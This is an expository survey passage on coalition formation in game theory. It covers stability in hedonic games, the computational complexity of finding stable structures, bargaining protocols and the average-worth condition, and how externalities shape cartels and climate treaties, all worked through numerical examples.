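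A stronger result holds when friendship is mutual. Aziz and Brandl (2012) proved in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* that a closely related procedure then produces a structure in which no set of players can move, to new or existing coalitions, so that at least one of them gains and none loses.

### Adding up or averaging

A player in a group of ten can belong to 512 different coalitions, and few people could rank them all. Researchers therefore usually assume that each player gives every other player a number, and that these numbers determine how much the player likes a coalition.

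In an *additively separable* hedonic game, player i's payoff from coalition S is Σ vᵢ(j), the sum of the numbers vᵢ(j) that i gives to each other member j. In a *fractional* hedonic game, the payoff is that sum divided by |S|, the size of the coalition including i.

The office example is a fractional game. Suppose Dana and Eli value each other at 3 and Fay at −1, while Fay values Dana at 3 and Eli at 1. Fay's payoffs are as follows.

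| Fay's coalition | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| with Dana | 3 | 1.5 |
| all three | 4 | 1.33 |
| with Eli | 1 | 0.5 |
| alone | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the numbers reverses Fay's first two choices and leaves Dana's and Eli's rankings unchanged. Fay, who likes Eli a little, now prefers to have him in the room. If Dana and Fay are sharing, Eli can join them and all three gain, so that structure is no longer stable even under the contractual notion.

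*Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with six people in two close groups of three. Each person is friends with the other two in their group and with one person in the other group, and values a friend at 1 and anyone else at 0. If a person's payoff is the sum of these values, the only core-stable structure puts all six together, where each has three friends instead of two. If the payoff is the average, each person gets 3/6 in the full group and 2/3 in their group of three, so the two groups separate. Averaging suits a political party whose members want to agree with most of their colleagues, while adding suits a network where the value of a contact doesn't depend on who else belongs.

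Neither kind of game always has a stable structure. Woeginger's additive example has five people at a round table. Each values the neighbour on their left at 2, the neighbour on their right at 1 and the other two at −4. Any coalition of three or more includes someone who would rather be alone, so only pairs of neighbours can last, and at least one person is left over. That person can always attract the neighbour on their right, who prefers a left-hand neighbour to a right-hand one. This leaves someone else alone, who can do the same. Aziz and colleagues found a fractional game with no stable structure in which 40 players value one another at only 0 or 1 and all values are mutual.

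### How hard a stable structure is to find

We can check the five structures of a three-player game by hand, but ten players have 115,975 structures and twenty have more than 51 trillion. Checking them all soon becomes impractical, so researchers ask whether a faster method exists. They call a method quick if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game's description. A problem is in the class *NP* if we can quickly check a proposed solution, and a problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for NP-complete problems.

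Coralio Ballester proved in 2004 that deciding whether a hedonic game has a core-stable structure is NP-complete when each player lists the coalitions they like at least as much as being alone. The proof, as Woeginger presents it, uses the roommate cycle as a building block. It starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether we can choose trios from a permitted list so that everyone is in exactly one. In the corresponding hedonic game, the permitted trios are each person's favourite coalitions, and each person also has two companions. If the trios can cover everyone, each pair of companions can share a room and the structure is stable. Otherwise, someone is left out and cycles with their companions as Gil does with Hana and Ivo, so no structure is stable.

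In Ballester's games, players can check a proposed structure quickly by going through the lists. In additively separable games, even this check is hard, because the blocking coalition could be any of an enormous number. Woeginger proved that deciding whether a core-stable structure exists in these games is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP. The question has two layers: is there a structure that every coalition fails to block? Aziz and colleagues proved the same completeness result for fractional games.

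| What players care about | Is a core-stable structure guaranteed? | Deciding whether one exists | Checking a proposed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their partner in a pair, with no ties | No | Quick | Quick |
| Their two partners in a trio | No | NP-complete | Quick |
| The size of the coalition | No | NP-complete | Quick |
| The sum of their values for the members | No | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Hard |
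| The average of their values | No | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Hard |
| Having few enemies, then many friends | Yes | Not needed | Hard |

The first row is the roommate problem. Robert Irving found a fast algorithm for it in 1985, but the problem becomes NP-complete when each room holds three people.

The last row shows that a guarantee that a stable structure exists may be of little practical use. If people avoid enemies above all, the members of a stable coalition must all be friends with one another. A largest set of mutual friends would block any structure in which none of them had a coalition as large, so every stable structure must contain a largest set, and finding one is NP-hard. For friend-oriented players, a computer can find a stable structure quickly by following the arrows.

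In *altruistic* hedonic games, a player's payoff also depends on how much their friends in the coalition like it. Players may put their own view first, put their friends' views first or weigh the two equally, and they may consider either their friends' average payoff or the lowest. Rothe and Schlotter (2025), in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, proved that checking whether a coalition structure is core stable is computationally hard in the four versions that had remained open. A blocking coalition needs many friendships but few members, so finding one can amount to finding a large set of mutual friends.

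One of their examples also shows that this kind of altruism can have the odd effect of making someone leave an unhappy friend behind. Five people are in a coalition, and each person's own payoff is 5 for every friend in it and −1 for every enemy. The fifth person's only friend is the fourth, so the fifth's own payoff is 5 − 3 = 2. The fourth has three friends and one enemy, which gives 14, and would stay for selfish reasons. But if each person's payoff is the lowest among their own and those of their friends in the coalition, the fourth gets only 2 because of the fifth. The other four leave together, because the fifth's payoff then no longer counts and each of them gets 9.

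Without limits on coalition size, a structure that is contractually individually stable, the weakest of the four notions, always exists, and a computer can quickly find one in an additively separable game. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* that such a structure may not exist if coalitions also have a minimum size. Suppose a teacher wants four students to work in groups of two or three, so they must form two pairs. One student, Mia, is friends with the other three, who are indifferent to one another. Either student in the other pair will want to leave their partner and join Mia. Nobody objects, because Mia is pleased and the other two students are indifferent, so no pairing is stable. If the teacher forbids students to leave a group that would become too small, every pairing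 is stable.

When coalition size has only an upper limit, a contractually individually stable structure always exists and a computer can find one quickly, but deciding whether an individually or Nash-stable one exists is NP-complete, even if the limit is two. Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of coalitions and bounded the size of each in *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games*. They found that even deciding whether everyone can do at least as well as alone is then difficult, although without these constraints the answer is always yes.

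### Whether moves settle down

Players do not need to calculate a stable structure if their own moves lead them to one, but this can fail even with only two players. If Gil wants to live with Hana and Hana wants to live alone, he moves in whenever they live apart and she then moves out, so no structure is Nash stable.

Moves can also cycle even when stable structures exist. Woeginger describes a market with four men and four women, who can pair up in 24 ways, five of them stable. Whenever a man and a woman prefer each other to their partners, they pair up, and the two people they leave pair up with each other. This process reaches a stable matching from three of the 19 unstable ones and cycles forever from the other 16, although deferred acceptance would find a stable matching in a few rounds.

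Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, studied how hard it is to predict the outcome when players move one at a time. In additively separable and fractional games, it is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of moves from a given starting point ends in a stable structure, and also hard to decide whether every sequence does. These results hold for Nash and individual stability, and for rules under which a majority of members can admit a newcomer or release a leaver. They fail only when the coalition a player leaves and the one they join must both agree unanimously.

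Under that strictest rule, the players always stop moving eventually. Each move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so the players can never return to an earlier structure, and there are only finitely many structures. Zech and Bullinger proved that if players in an additively separable game start alone, any stable structure they can reach takes at most one move each. But unless the players know which structure they are aiming for, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

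Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that an additively separable game always has a Nash-stable structure if any two players assign each other the same value. Players who gain by moving can do so one at a time, without anyone's consent, and the moves eventually stop. Suppose a player gains 2 by moving. The people they join gain in total what the mover gets from them, and the people they leave lose what the mover got before, so the others also gain 2 in total. Each move therefore raises the total payoff, which cannot rise forever. The argument does not cover moves by groups, and some of these games have no core-stable structure.

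### What hardness means for a prediction

Players can reach a stable structure only if they can find one. If, as most computer scientists believe, certain problems have no quick solution, then in some games the players must either search for a very long time or stop at an unstable structure. Otherwise, a computer could solve those problems quickly by imitating the players' moves. The same difficulty arises even when players try to avoid enemies, although a stable structure always exists in those games.

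When it is computationally hard to check whether a coalition structure is stable, the structure may last only because nobody has noticed a coalition that would block it, so its survival does not prove that it is stable. Even in the six-person laboratory markets of Agranov and colleagues, people left many better deals unmade.

These results describe the worst cases of large games, however, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Three flatmates can compare all five possible structures, and people who agree on who the best partners are can form one coalition after another. Bullinger and colleagues report that when the players' values are random, additively separable games usually have no Nash-stable structure but do have an individually stable one that a computer can find quickly. It is therefore safer to predict a stable outcome for groups that can refuse newcomers than for groups that anyone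 can join.

Researchers have recently applied the idea to groups of AI agents. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran 2,400 trials with agents built on the language models GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The agents reached Nash-stable structures in 41.8% of cases with ordinary prompts and in 73.2% with prompts that guided them step by step in comparing coalitions. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, treats the choice of agents for a task as a cooperative game but leaves hedonic stability to future work.

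The most encouraging evidence on large games comes from models of local government. Aziz and colleagues describe work by Eric Weese and others, who modelled the mergers and splits of political jurisdictions as a fractional hedonic game in which larger jurisdictions save money but combine people who want different things. Every game they generated at random had a core-stable structure. They also modelled historical boundary changes in Japan, with up to about 1,000 players. Their program repeatedly searched for a blocking coalition and let it form, and it always reached a stable structure, typically within a few hours. The program was given every player's preferences and could search systematically for objections, while towns negotiating a merger have to discover preferences and objections as they go.

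## Coalitions formed by offers and refusals

Towns that want to merge have to make each other offers, and so do firms looking for partners. The core and other stability concepts leave these offers out. They show whether an outcome would last once the players reached it, but not how the players would reach it.

In bargaining models, a coalition forms when one player proposes it and the others accept. The outcome depends on who may propose and on what a player loses by refusing. In the 100–90–70 game, for example, B might accept less than 50 from A if refusing means a long wait and the risk that A turns to C. The *protocol* is the set of rules for who may propose, who must answer and what follows a refusal. Agreements are still binding once made, but each player negotiates alone and in their own interest.

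### From two bargainers to many

The modern theory begins with Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two people divide a sum of money by taking turns making offers. A payoff that arrives one round later is worth only δ times as much, where the *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for very patient players.

Suppose A and B are dividing 90, and let m be the least that either will accept. A player who refuses an offer makes the next one, offering the other m and keeping 90 − m. Since this comes a round later, it is worth δ(90 − m) today, where δ is the discount factor per round. The least a responder will accept is therefore m = δ(90 − m), which gives m = 90δ/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the responder gets 42.6 and the proposer 47.4. If δ is 0.99, they get 44.8 and 45.2. Rubinstein showed that this is the only outcome when neither player believes threats that the other would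 not carry out, and that the first offer is accepted.

David Baron and John Ferejohn adapted the idea to legislatures in 1989. A random draw picks the member who makes a proposal, and a majority can pass it. Suppose three members divide a prize of 1. Each expects a third before any draw, so a responder accepts δ/3, the discounted value of waiting for the next draw. The proposer needs only one other vote, so if members are patient, the proposer keeps about two thirds, one partner gets about a third and the other member gets nothing.

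Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993), in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, extended the approach to games in which every coalition has its own worth, so a proposer chooses partners as well as shares. In their model, the first player to refuse an offer makes the next one. Akira Okada (1996) studied the same problem with the next proposer drawn at random. Kawamori (2006), in *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, built a model that includes both protocols as extreme cases.

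### One negotiation, step by step

Ray and Vohra describe a version that also covers both protocols:

1. A proposer names a coalition that includes the proposer, and a division of its worth.
2. The other members accept or refuse, one after another.
3. If they all accept, the coalition forms and its members take no further part. The remaining players carry on negotiating.
4. If someone refuses, a round passes. With probability μ, the first player to refuse makes the next proposal. Otherwise one of the other remaining players does, each with equal probability.

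If μ is 1, whoever refuses always proposes next. With three players and μ equal to 1/3, everyone has the same chance.

Theorists usually look for equilibria in *stationary* strategies, in which a player's choices depend on who is still negotiating and what is on offer, but not on how earlier rounds went. Without this restriction, three or more players can sustain many outcomes by rewarding and punishing one another for past behaviour. The restriction makes predictions more precise, but it excludes grudges and reputations, which real negotiators may have.

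Suppose that every proposer offers to form the grand coalition and that everyone accepts. Let m be the least that a responder will take. A player who refuses proposes next with probability μ, pays m to each of the other n − 1 players and keeps the rest. With probability 1 − μ somebody else proposes, and the player gets m. Either way, the payoff comes a round later, so

m = δ{μ[v(N) − (n − 1)m] + (1 − μ)m}.

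Solving for m gives

m = δμv(N) / [(1 − δ) + δμn].

As δ approaches 1, m approaches v(N)/n, an equal share. This holds for every μ above 0, so even a small chance of making the next offer brings m close to an equal share if the players are patient enough.

The minimum offer a player will accept is the same for every player. Refusing gives a player a chance to divide v(N), and this chance is worth the same to a player with good alternatives as to a player with none. A proposer must therefore offer A and C the same minimum, even though A contributes more.

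### The average-worth condition

A proposer has to pay m to each partner, so leaving one out saves m. If a proposer includes everyone, the proposer keeps v(N) − (n − 1)m. By approaching only the other members of a smaller coalition S with s members, the proposer would keep v(S) − (s − 1)m. Everyone will propose the grand coalition only if the first amount is at least as large as the second for every S. As δ approaches 1 and m approaches v(N)/n, this becomes

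v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s.

Ray and Vohra therefore conclude that if agreements are irreversible and players are very patient, the grand coalition can form at once, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition has a higher worth per member. This condition is also sufficient under the protocols of Chatterjee and colleagues and of Okada.

The 90–70–50 game fails the condition because the grand coalition averages 40 per member, while the coalition of A and B averages 45. The table shows A's choice when whoever refuses an offer proposes next and everyone expects the grand coalition to form.

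| Discount factor | Least a responder accepts | A keeps by proposing all three | A keeps by proposing only to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 51.4 |
| 0.99 | 39.9 | 40.3 | 50.1 |

When δ is above 0.5, A does better by leaving C out. If the players are more impatient, responders accept so little that A would include both.

The 90–70–50 game has a core, which suggests that the grand coalition will form, yet patient firms cannot always reach it by bargaining. In the core, C gets at most 30, the amount it adds to the pair of A and B. But C can refuse offers as effectively as anyone else in the negotiation, so it would demand about 40 if everyone expected the grand coalition to form. A and B would not agree to that, because C adds only 30.

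The average-worth condition holds exactly when an equal split among all the players is in the core, which is a stronger requirement than the core being non-empty. When the pairs earn 90, 70 and 50, the core is non-empty if the three firms together earn at least 105, but the grand coalition forms regardless of who proposes first only if they earn at least 135. When the pairs earn 100, 90 and 70, the thresholds are 130 and 150.

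The two requirements coincide when all players are alike, so that a coalition's worth depends only on its size. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, shows that such a game has a non-empty core exactly when the grand coalition has the highest average worth. The two requirements therefore conflict only when some players contribute more than others.

### What the firms do instead

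Ray also gives a procedure for calculating what happens when the condition fails, if whoever refuses makes the next offer:

1. Find the coalition with the highest average worth. Each of its members will accept that average.
2. For the remaining players, find the coalition that leaves them the most per head after they have paid any partners from the first group their price.
3. Repeat until every player has a price.

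In the 90–70–50 game, the coalition of A and B has the highest average per firm, so each has a price of 45. C does best by proposing the grand coalition, paying A and B 45 each and keeping 30. In the 100–90–70 game, A and B each have a price of 50. C would keep only 20 by including both, so C makes an offer to A alone, pays 50 and keeps 40. The table shows the equilibrium outcomes for very patient firms, with payoffs to A, B and C in that order.

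| First proposer | 90–70–50 game | 100–90–70 game |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and B: (45, 45, 0) | A and B: (50, 50, 0) |
| B | A and B: (45, 45, 0) | A and B: (50, 50, 0) |
| C | All three: (45, 45, 30) | A and C: (50, 0, 40) |

In the 90–70–50 game, the firms lose 30 of their possible 120 unless C makes the first offer. When C does, the result is in the core. Chatterjee and colleagues prove more generally that if a stationary equilibrium is efficient, its payoffs approach a point in the core as players become more patient. In the 100–90–70 game, the core is empty and the grand coalition never forms.

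A and B share equally in the 90–70–50 game, although A and C could earn 70 together and B and C only 50. A's better alternative doesn't help, because C would want 30 and leave A with 40, which is less than the 45 that A gets from B. Ray illustrates the point with two people who can earn 1 together. If one of them could earn 0.4 alone, they still split the 1 equally. If that person could earn 0.6 alone, their share is exactly 0.6. An alternative raises a player's share only when it beats the share that bargaining would give without it. The nucleolus instead gives A 60 and B 40.

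When δ is 0.99, A and B exclude C over a difference of 0.15. If C refuses an offer, C can propose next, give A and B 44.77 each and keep 30.45, which is worth 30.15 a round earlier. So C will not accept less than 30.15, but adds only 30 by joining. Including C would leave A and B 0.15 worse off between them, so they pair up without C, and the group as a whole loses 30.

Drawing the next proposer at random removes most of this loss. *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games* (Okada, 2012) classifies every stationary equilibrium of three-player games in which each player always has a one in three chance of proposing. By Okada's formulas, A and B leave C out of the 90–70–50 game about 3% of the time if δ is 0.9 and about 0.5% if δ is 0.99. As the players become more patient, the probability that the grand coalition forms approaches 1 and the payoffs approach (45, 45, 30).

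This happens because C no longer has a guaranteed reply. If A and B always left C out, C would expect little from refusing and so would accept little, and A and B would then want to include C. If they always included C, C would ask for more than 30 and they would stop including C. They therefore include C just often enough that C asks for exactly 30, the amount C adds.

The payoffs (45, 45, 30) are also the core allocation with the largest product, 60,750. The product is 48,000 for the nucleolus and 60,000 for the Shapley value. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, study negotiations in which only one coalition can form and a random draw picks each proposer. They prove that if an efficient stationary equilibrium exists as players become more patient, it must give the core allocation with the largest product. They also find that a non-empty core does not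 guarantee such an equilibrium.

Random draws do not make the outcome of the 100–90–70 game efficient. Its core is empty, and Okada notes that every stationary equilibrium is inefficient in that case. In an equilibrium of this game, each firm's expected payoff equals what it adds to the other two, which is 50 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. When the firms are very patient, all three agree about 31% of the time. A and B pair up 33% of the time, A and C 22%, and B and C 13%. Together the firms earn 100 on average out of a possible 120.

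The argument that the outcome will be inefficient is therefore stronger for games with an empty core than for games like 90–70–50. In those games, the theorem still shows that agreement among all three players cannot be certain, but the loss can be large or nearly zero depending on what happens after a player refuses an offer.

### The ringleader

Ray and Vohra use a simpler example to isolate the cause of these losses. Each of three players earns nothing alone, any pair earns 1 in total, and all three together earn 1 + ε, where ε is between 0 and 0.5. A random draw picks a *ringleader*, who may form any coalition. The members must divide a fraction k of the coalition's worth equally, and the ringleader keeps the rest.

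The ringleader's total from a coalition of three is (1 + ε)(1 − 2k/3), since two thirds of the shared part goes to the others. From a pair, the ringleader gets 1 − k/2. Comparing the two shows that the ringleader chooses all three only if

k ≤ 6ε/(1 + 4ε).

If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 0.43. The table shows the ringleader's payoff on either side of it.

| Fraction divided equally | Ringleader's payoff with all three | Ringleader's payoff in a pair | Choice |
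|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | All three |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.80 | All three |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 | Pair |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | Pair |

At k = 0 the ringleader takes everything and so wants the total to be as large as possible. As k rises, the ringleader gives up more by adding a partner, because the newcomer takes a share of the whole sum, not just of the extra 0.1. Equal division gives the others more if the ringleader includes them, but it also makes the ringleader more likely to leave one of them out.

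In the ringleader example, the division of power determines which coalition forms, even though everyone knows the facts, nobody prevents any agreement and no coalition affects the payoffs of outsiders. This contrasts with a widely held view in economics, dating to Ronald Coase's work in 1960, that people who know all the relevant facts and can make binding agreements will bargain their way to an efficient outcome. On that view, if they can also pay each other, their bargaining power should affect only how they divide the gains.

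Ray explains that a proposer sometimes turns down a larger total because the proposer's own share would be smaller. Adding a partner means giving part of the total away, since a partner who gets too little can refuse and make a counter-offer. The proposer no longer has this reason to turn down a larger total if one player makes all the offers and the others can only accept or refuse, but that player then takes almost everything.

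A defender of Coase can answer that something must be limiting contracts, and Ray and Vohra agree. In this game, a pair that has formed cannot later admit the third player, and allowing renegotiation can restore efficiency in games like this one. The excluded player also cannot promise in advance not to use the power that a refusal would give. How much the inefficiency matters in practice therefore depends on how hard it is to reopen a deal. Two merged firms may find it harder to admit a third than two parties with a pact for a single vote would.

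### Does the protocol decide everything?

The main objection to bargaining models is that their predictions depend on the rules of the negotiation, which real negotiators rarely write down. In the majority game, the two winners split the prize about equally if whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, but about two thirds to one third if each proposer is chosen at random.

A small change in who proposes next can change which coalition forms. Ray describes an employer who can produce 1 with either of two workers and 1.2 with both, while the workers can produce nothing without the employer. If the player who refuses an offer always makes the next one, patient players form a pair. The employer and one worker take half each, the other worker has no job, and 0.2 of possible output is lost. If there is any chance, however small, that another player proposes instead, Ray's calculation suggests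 that the employer almost always hires both workers, pays each 0.2 and keeps 0.8.

A protocol can also produce unrealistic behaviour. In another of Ray's examples, a weak player can earn 50 with any of three others, and any two of those three can earn 100 together. If the weak player proposes first, any partner will want about 50, which leaves almost nothing. The weak player therefore makes an offer that someone is sure to refuse, waits for two of the others to pair up and then splits 50 with the one who remains. Ray warns against taking this delay seriously, since it arises partly because the rules do not let a player pass the turn.

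Some protocols lead to the grand coalition in every superadditive game, but only by restricting which offers players can make. In a 1996 model by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, each proposer must make an offer to everyone still negotiating, and the players' expected payoffs match the Shapley value. Ray and Vohra point out that proposers in such a model cannot leave anyone out, so it cannot show which coalitions players would choose.

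Some results hold across a wide range of protocols, which is the best reply to the objection. The average-worth condition applies whenever the player who refuses an offer has some chance of proposing next. This includes the rule of Chatterjee and colleagues, Okada's random draws and the rules between them. Under all of these rules, the grand coalition is not certain to form if a smaller coalition has a higher average worth, though the protocol affects how often it fails to form.

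Suppose any pair earns 100 and all three players together earn a larger amount b. Ray shows that when b is below 150, the grand coalition cannot be certain to form, whatever the chance that a player who refuses an offer proposes next. If the refuser always proposes next, the grand coalition never forms when b is below 150. If a random draw picks every proposer, it may form some of the time once b is above 125. When b is 140, the most efficient equilibrium produces it 75% of the time. When b is 110, as in the ringleader example, it does not form under either rule.

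Ray considers it realistic that the coalition that forms can depend on who proposes first, because players who want different coalitions would use the first move differently. A theory that predicted the same coalition whoever proposed first would leave out part of what people compete for in a negotiation.

### A bridge back to the core

If bargaining can leave some of the available surplus unclaimed even when the core is non-empty, the core may seem to lack a foundation in what individual negotiators do. Perry and Reny (1994), in *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core*, try to provide one. They observe that the core has been motivated by individual behaviour since Edgeworth, although its definition doesn't mention offers and counter-offers. They therefore try to model Edgeworth's story as closely as possible.

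Time runs continuously rather than in rounds, and any player can make a proposal or stay silent at any moment. A new proposal replaces the one on the table. A proposal binds the members of a coalition once they have all agreed to it, but they can still add members or change the division if they all consent. The deal becomes final only when a member chooses to leave the negotiation, which makes the whole coalition leave and collect its payoff. Because time is continuous, players always have time to reject a proposal outside the core before anyone can act on it.

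In the 90–70–50 game, suppose A and B have agreed to take 45 each. Under the protocol of Chatterjee and colleagues, they would leave at once and C would get nothing. Under Perry and Reny's protocol, C can propose that all three share the 120, with 50 each for A and B and 20 for C. A and B would each gain 5, so they have a reason to wait and accept. Perry and Reny prove that in a superadditive game, every stationary equilibrium outcome is in the core. If every subgame also has a nonempty core, as in a market, the players can reach each core allocation in some equilibrium.

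The result supports the core as a description of open-ended negotiations, where people can interrupt one another and nobody has to close a deal early. In the 100–90–70 game, however, the core is empty. Since every stationary equilibrium leads to the core, the model has no stationary equilibrium there and again gives no prediction. Models with a cost of delay do give one, but they assume a particular protocol.

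The freedom to interrupt does not lead to the core in every model. *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core* (Platt, 2008) examines an earlier procedure by Roger Lagunoff. Players start from an existing arrangement, and each gets one turn to propose a coalition. A coalition forms only if all its members propose it on the same terms, and anyone left out ends up alone.

Platt's example involves three children who play catch. If Kit plays with only Lou or only Max, each of the two can get a payoff of up to 2. Lou and Max can get up to 3 each without Kit. All three together can share a total of 6, with at most 4 for any one child, and a child alone gets nothing. Lou currently gets 4 and the others get 1 each. Kit and Max could get 2 each by leaving to play together, so this arrangement is not in the core.

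But Kit has to speak first, then Lou, then Max. If Kit proposes to leave with Max, Lou will offer Max 3, because Lou would otherwise be alone. Max will accept, and Kit will get nothing. Kit foresees this and stays quiet, so Lou keeps 4 without having to make the offer.

Lou's threat works only because Lou can make the offer to Max after Kit's proposal and withhold it otherwise. Stationary strategies in Perry and Reny's model rule this out. If Lou would agree to 3 each with Max after Kit's proposal, Lou would also agree to it before. Max, who has only 1, would then suggest it straight away, so the original arrangement could not last.

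Platt compares these and several other procedures and concludes that a negotiation reliably reaches the core only if its rules limit what outsiders can do while others consider a proposal, or ensure that outsiders lose nothing when a coalition leaves. The definition of the core leaves out how a departure affects the players left behind, and therefore any reasons they may have to prevent it.

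## How outsiders react when a group leaves

When A and B leave C in the three-firm games, they earn 90 or 100 whatever C does next. But when a firm leaves a cartel, its profit depends on whether the others stay together. Economists call it an *externality* when one coalition's formation changes the payoffs of players outside it.

### Worths that depend on other coalitions

Games with externalities need a partition function, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963. It gives a coalition S a worth v(S, π) for every coalition structure π that contains S. A characteristic function is the special case in which v(S, π) is the same for every π. Climate treaties are one example in Chander (2015), *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, because the signatories' payoffs also depend on what the other countries do.

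Ray and Vohra work through a market with three identical firms. Each unit costs 2 to make, and the price is 14 minus the number of units sold. As in Antoine Cournot's 1838 model of competition, each seller decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. A cartel acts as one seller, and its members share the profit equally. With m sellers, each sells 12/(m + 1) units at a profit of 12/(m + 1) per unit, and so earns 144/(m + 1)².

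| Structure | Sellers | Profit per seller | Payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1 | 36 | 12 each |
| A pair and a lone firm | 2 | 16 | 8 each in the pair, 16 for the lone firm |
| All separate | 3 | 9 | 9 each |

A firm's profit from leaving a three-firm cartel depends on how the other two react. It earns 16 if they stay together and 9 if they split. Each firm earns 12 in the cartel, so leaving is profitable only if the other two stay together. But each of them would then earn 8 and could get 9 by leaving too. Once they split, all three firms earn 9, and the firm that left first earns 3 less than it did in the cartel. It would keep its 16 only if the other two could not get out of their agreement.

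### A treaty among ten countries

The pair in the Cournot market splits because each member gains by leaving. In other games, the players left behind do better by staying together, which makes leaving much more tempting. Suppose ten identical countries can each make an effort q to cut pollution. The effort costs the country q²/2, and every country gains the sum of all ten efforts.

A country acting alone gains 1 from each unit of effort, and at effort q one more unit costs it q, so it chooses q = 1. If nobody cooperates, each country gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The members of a treaty with k countries count the gain to all k, so each chooses q = k. With all ten in the treaty, each chooses q = 10 and gets 100 − 50 = 50.

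If one country quits the full treaty and the other nine stay together, the total effort is 9 × 9 + 1 = 82. The quitter gets 81.5 and the others get 41.5 each. If the nine split up and every country acts alone, everyone gets 9.5. The quitter's payoff can therefore be far above or far below the 50 it gets under the full treaty, depending only on what the others do.

Suppose that the others always stay put. A country that quits a treaty of k members cuts its effort from k to 1, which saves (k² − 1)/2. It also loses some of its gain, since its own effort falls by k − 1 and each of the other k − 1 members cuts its effort by 1. The total effort falls by 2(k − 1), so quitting changes the country's payoff by

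(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

A member gains nothing by quitting a three-member treaty but does gain by quitting any larger one, so the largest treaty that gives no member a reason to quit has three members.

| Members | Payoff of a member | Payoff after quitting, if the others stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

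With a treaty of three, the seven outsiders get 15.5 each. None of them wants to join, because a member of a treaty of four gets only 14. Together the ten countries get 143, compared with 95 without a treaty and 500 with full cooperation. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) traces this pessimistic result to early 1990s papers by Scott Barrett and by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, which built on earlier work about cartels.

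In response, Finus and Maus proposed in 2008 that a treaty could attract more countries by asking each member for only part of the effort that would be best for the group. If members make half that effort, the largest stable treaty has six members. Each member makes an effort of 3, as in the treaty of three, and the ten countries have a combined payoff of 191.

### Assumptions about the outsiders

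The result that only three countries cooperate depends on the assumption that the others stay put. To define a core for such games, theorists have to choose an assumption about how outsiders react, and each choice gives a different core. *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2012) lists the main assumptions and who proposed them. The table applies them to the ten-country treaty.

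| Core | Proposed by | What outsiders do when a group leaves | Payoff of a lone quitter | Is the full treaty with equal shares stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Aumann | Whatever hurts the group most | 0.5 | Yes |
| Gamma | Chander and Tulkens | Split up, and each does what is best for itself | 9.5 | Yes |
| Delta | Hart and Kurz | Stay together | 81.5 | No |
| Recursive | Huang and Sjöström; Kóczy | Settle on an outcome in the core of their own remaining game | Uncertain | No, because two countries gain by leaving together |

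Under the alpha assumption, the quitter expects the other nine to make no effort, which leaves it with a payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because a country would get so little outside the treaty, the core includes very unequal terms. For example, one country could receive 0.5 while the other nine received 55.5 each.

The threat is hard to believe, because the nine would be far worse off making no effort than cooperating. *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) makes this objection with a market of two firms. With the costs and prices above, the firms earn 36 in total if they cooperate and 16 each if they compete. Under the alpha assumption, a firm that breaks off talks expects its rival to flood the market until neither can make a profit, so the core includes a split of 35 and 1. But a firm offered 1 can walk away and expect 16, because flooding the market would not benefit its rival.

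Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, developed the gamma core for international pollution. It is more moderate than the alpha core because outsiders stop cooperating but do not deliberately harm whoever left. Still, critics can ask why nine countries that would get 41.5 each by staying together would split up and get 9.5 each.

The defence is that the remaining countries would disband only for a while. *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) justifies the gamma core by assuming that coalitions can merge and split freely and care about where they finally end up. Suppose that payoffs arrive every year and that the full treaty returns one year after it has collapsed completely. By disbanding, each of the nine gets 9.5 in the first year and 50 in every later year instead of 41.5 a year, which is worthwhile if the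 yearly discount factor is above 0.79. The quitter gets 81.5 in the first year, 9.5 in the second and 50 a year after that, which is worse than 50 every year if the discount factor is above 0.78. So patient countries could deter a quitter, provided that everyone expects the full treaty to return. If it did not return, each of the nine would lose 32 a year by disbanding.

The recursive core applies the same stability test to the outsiders instead of assuming a fixed reaction. Once a group has left, the outsiders play a smaller game of their own. *Spectrum Leasing as an Incentive towards Uplink Macrocell and Femtocell Cooperation* (2011), a paper about mobile networks that interfere with one another, notes that the recursive core is the same as the ordinary core when there are no externalities.

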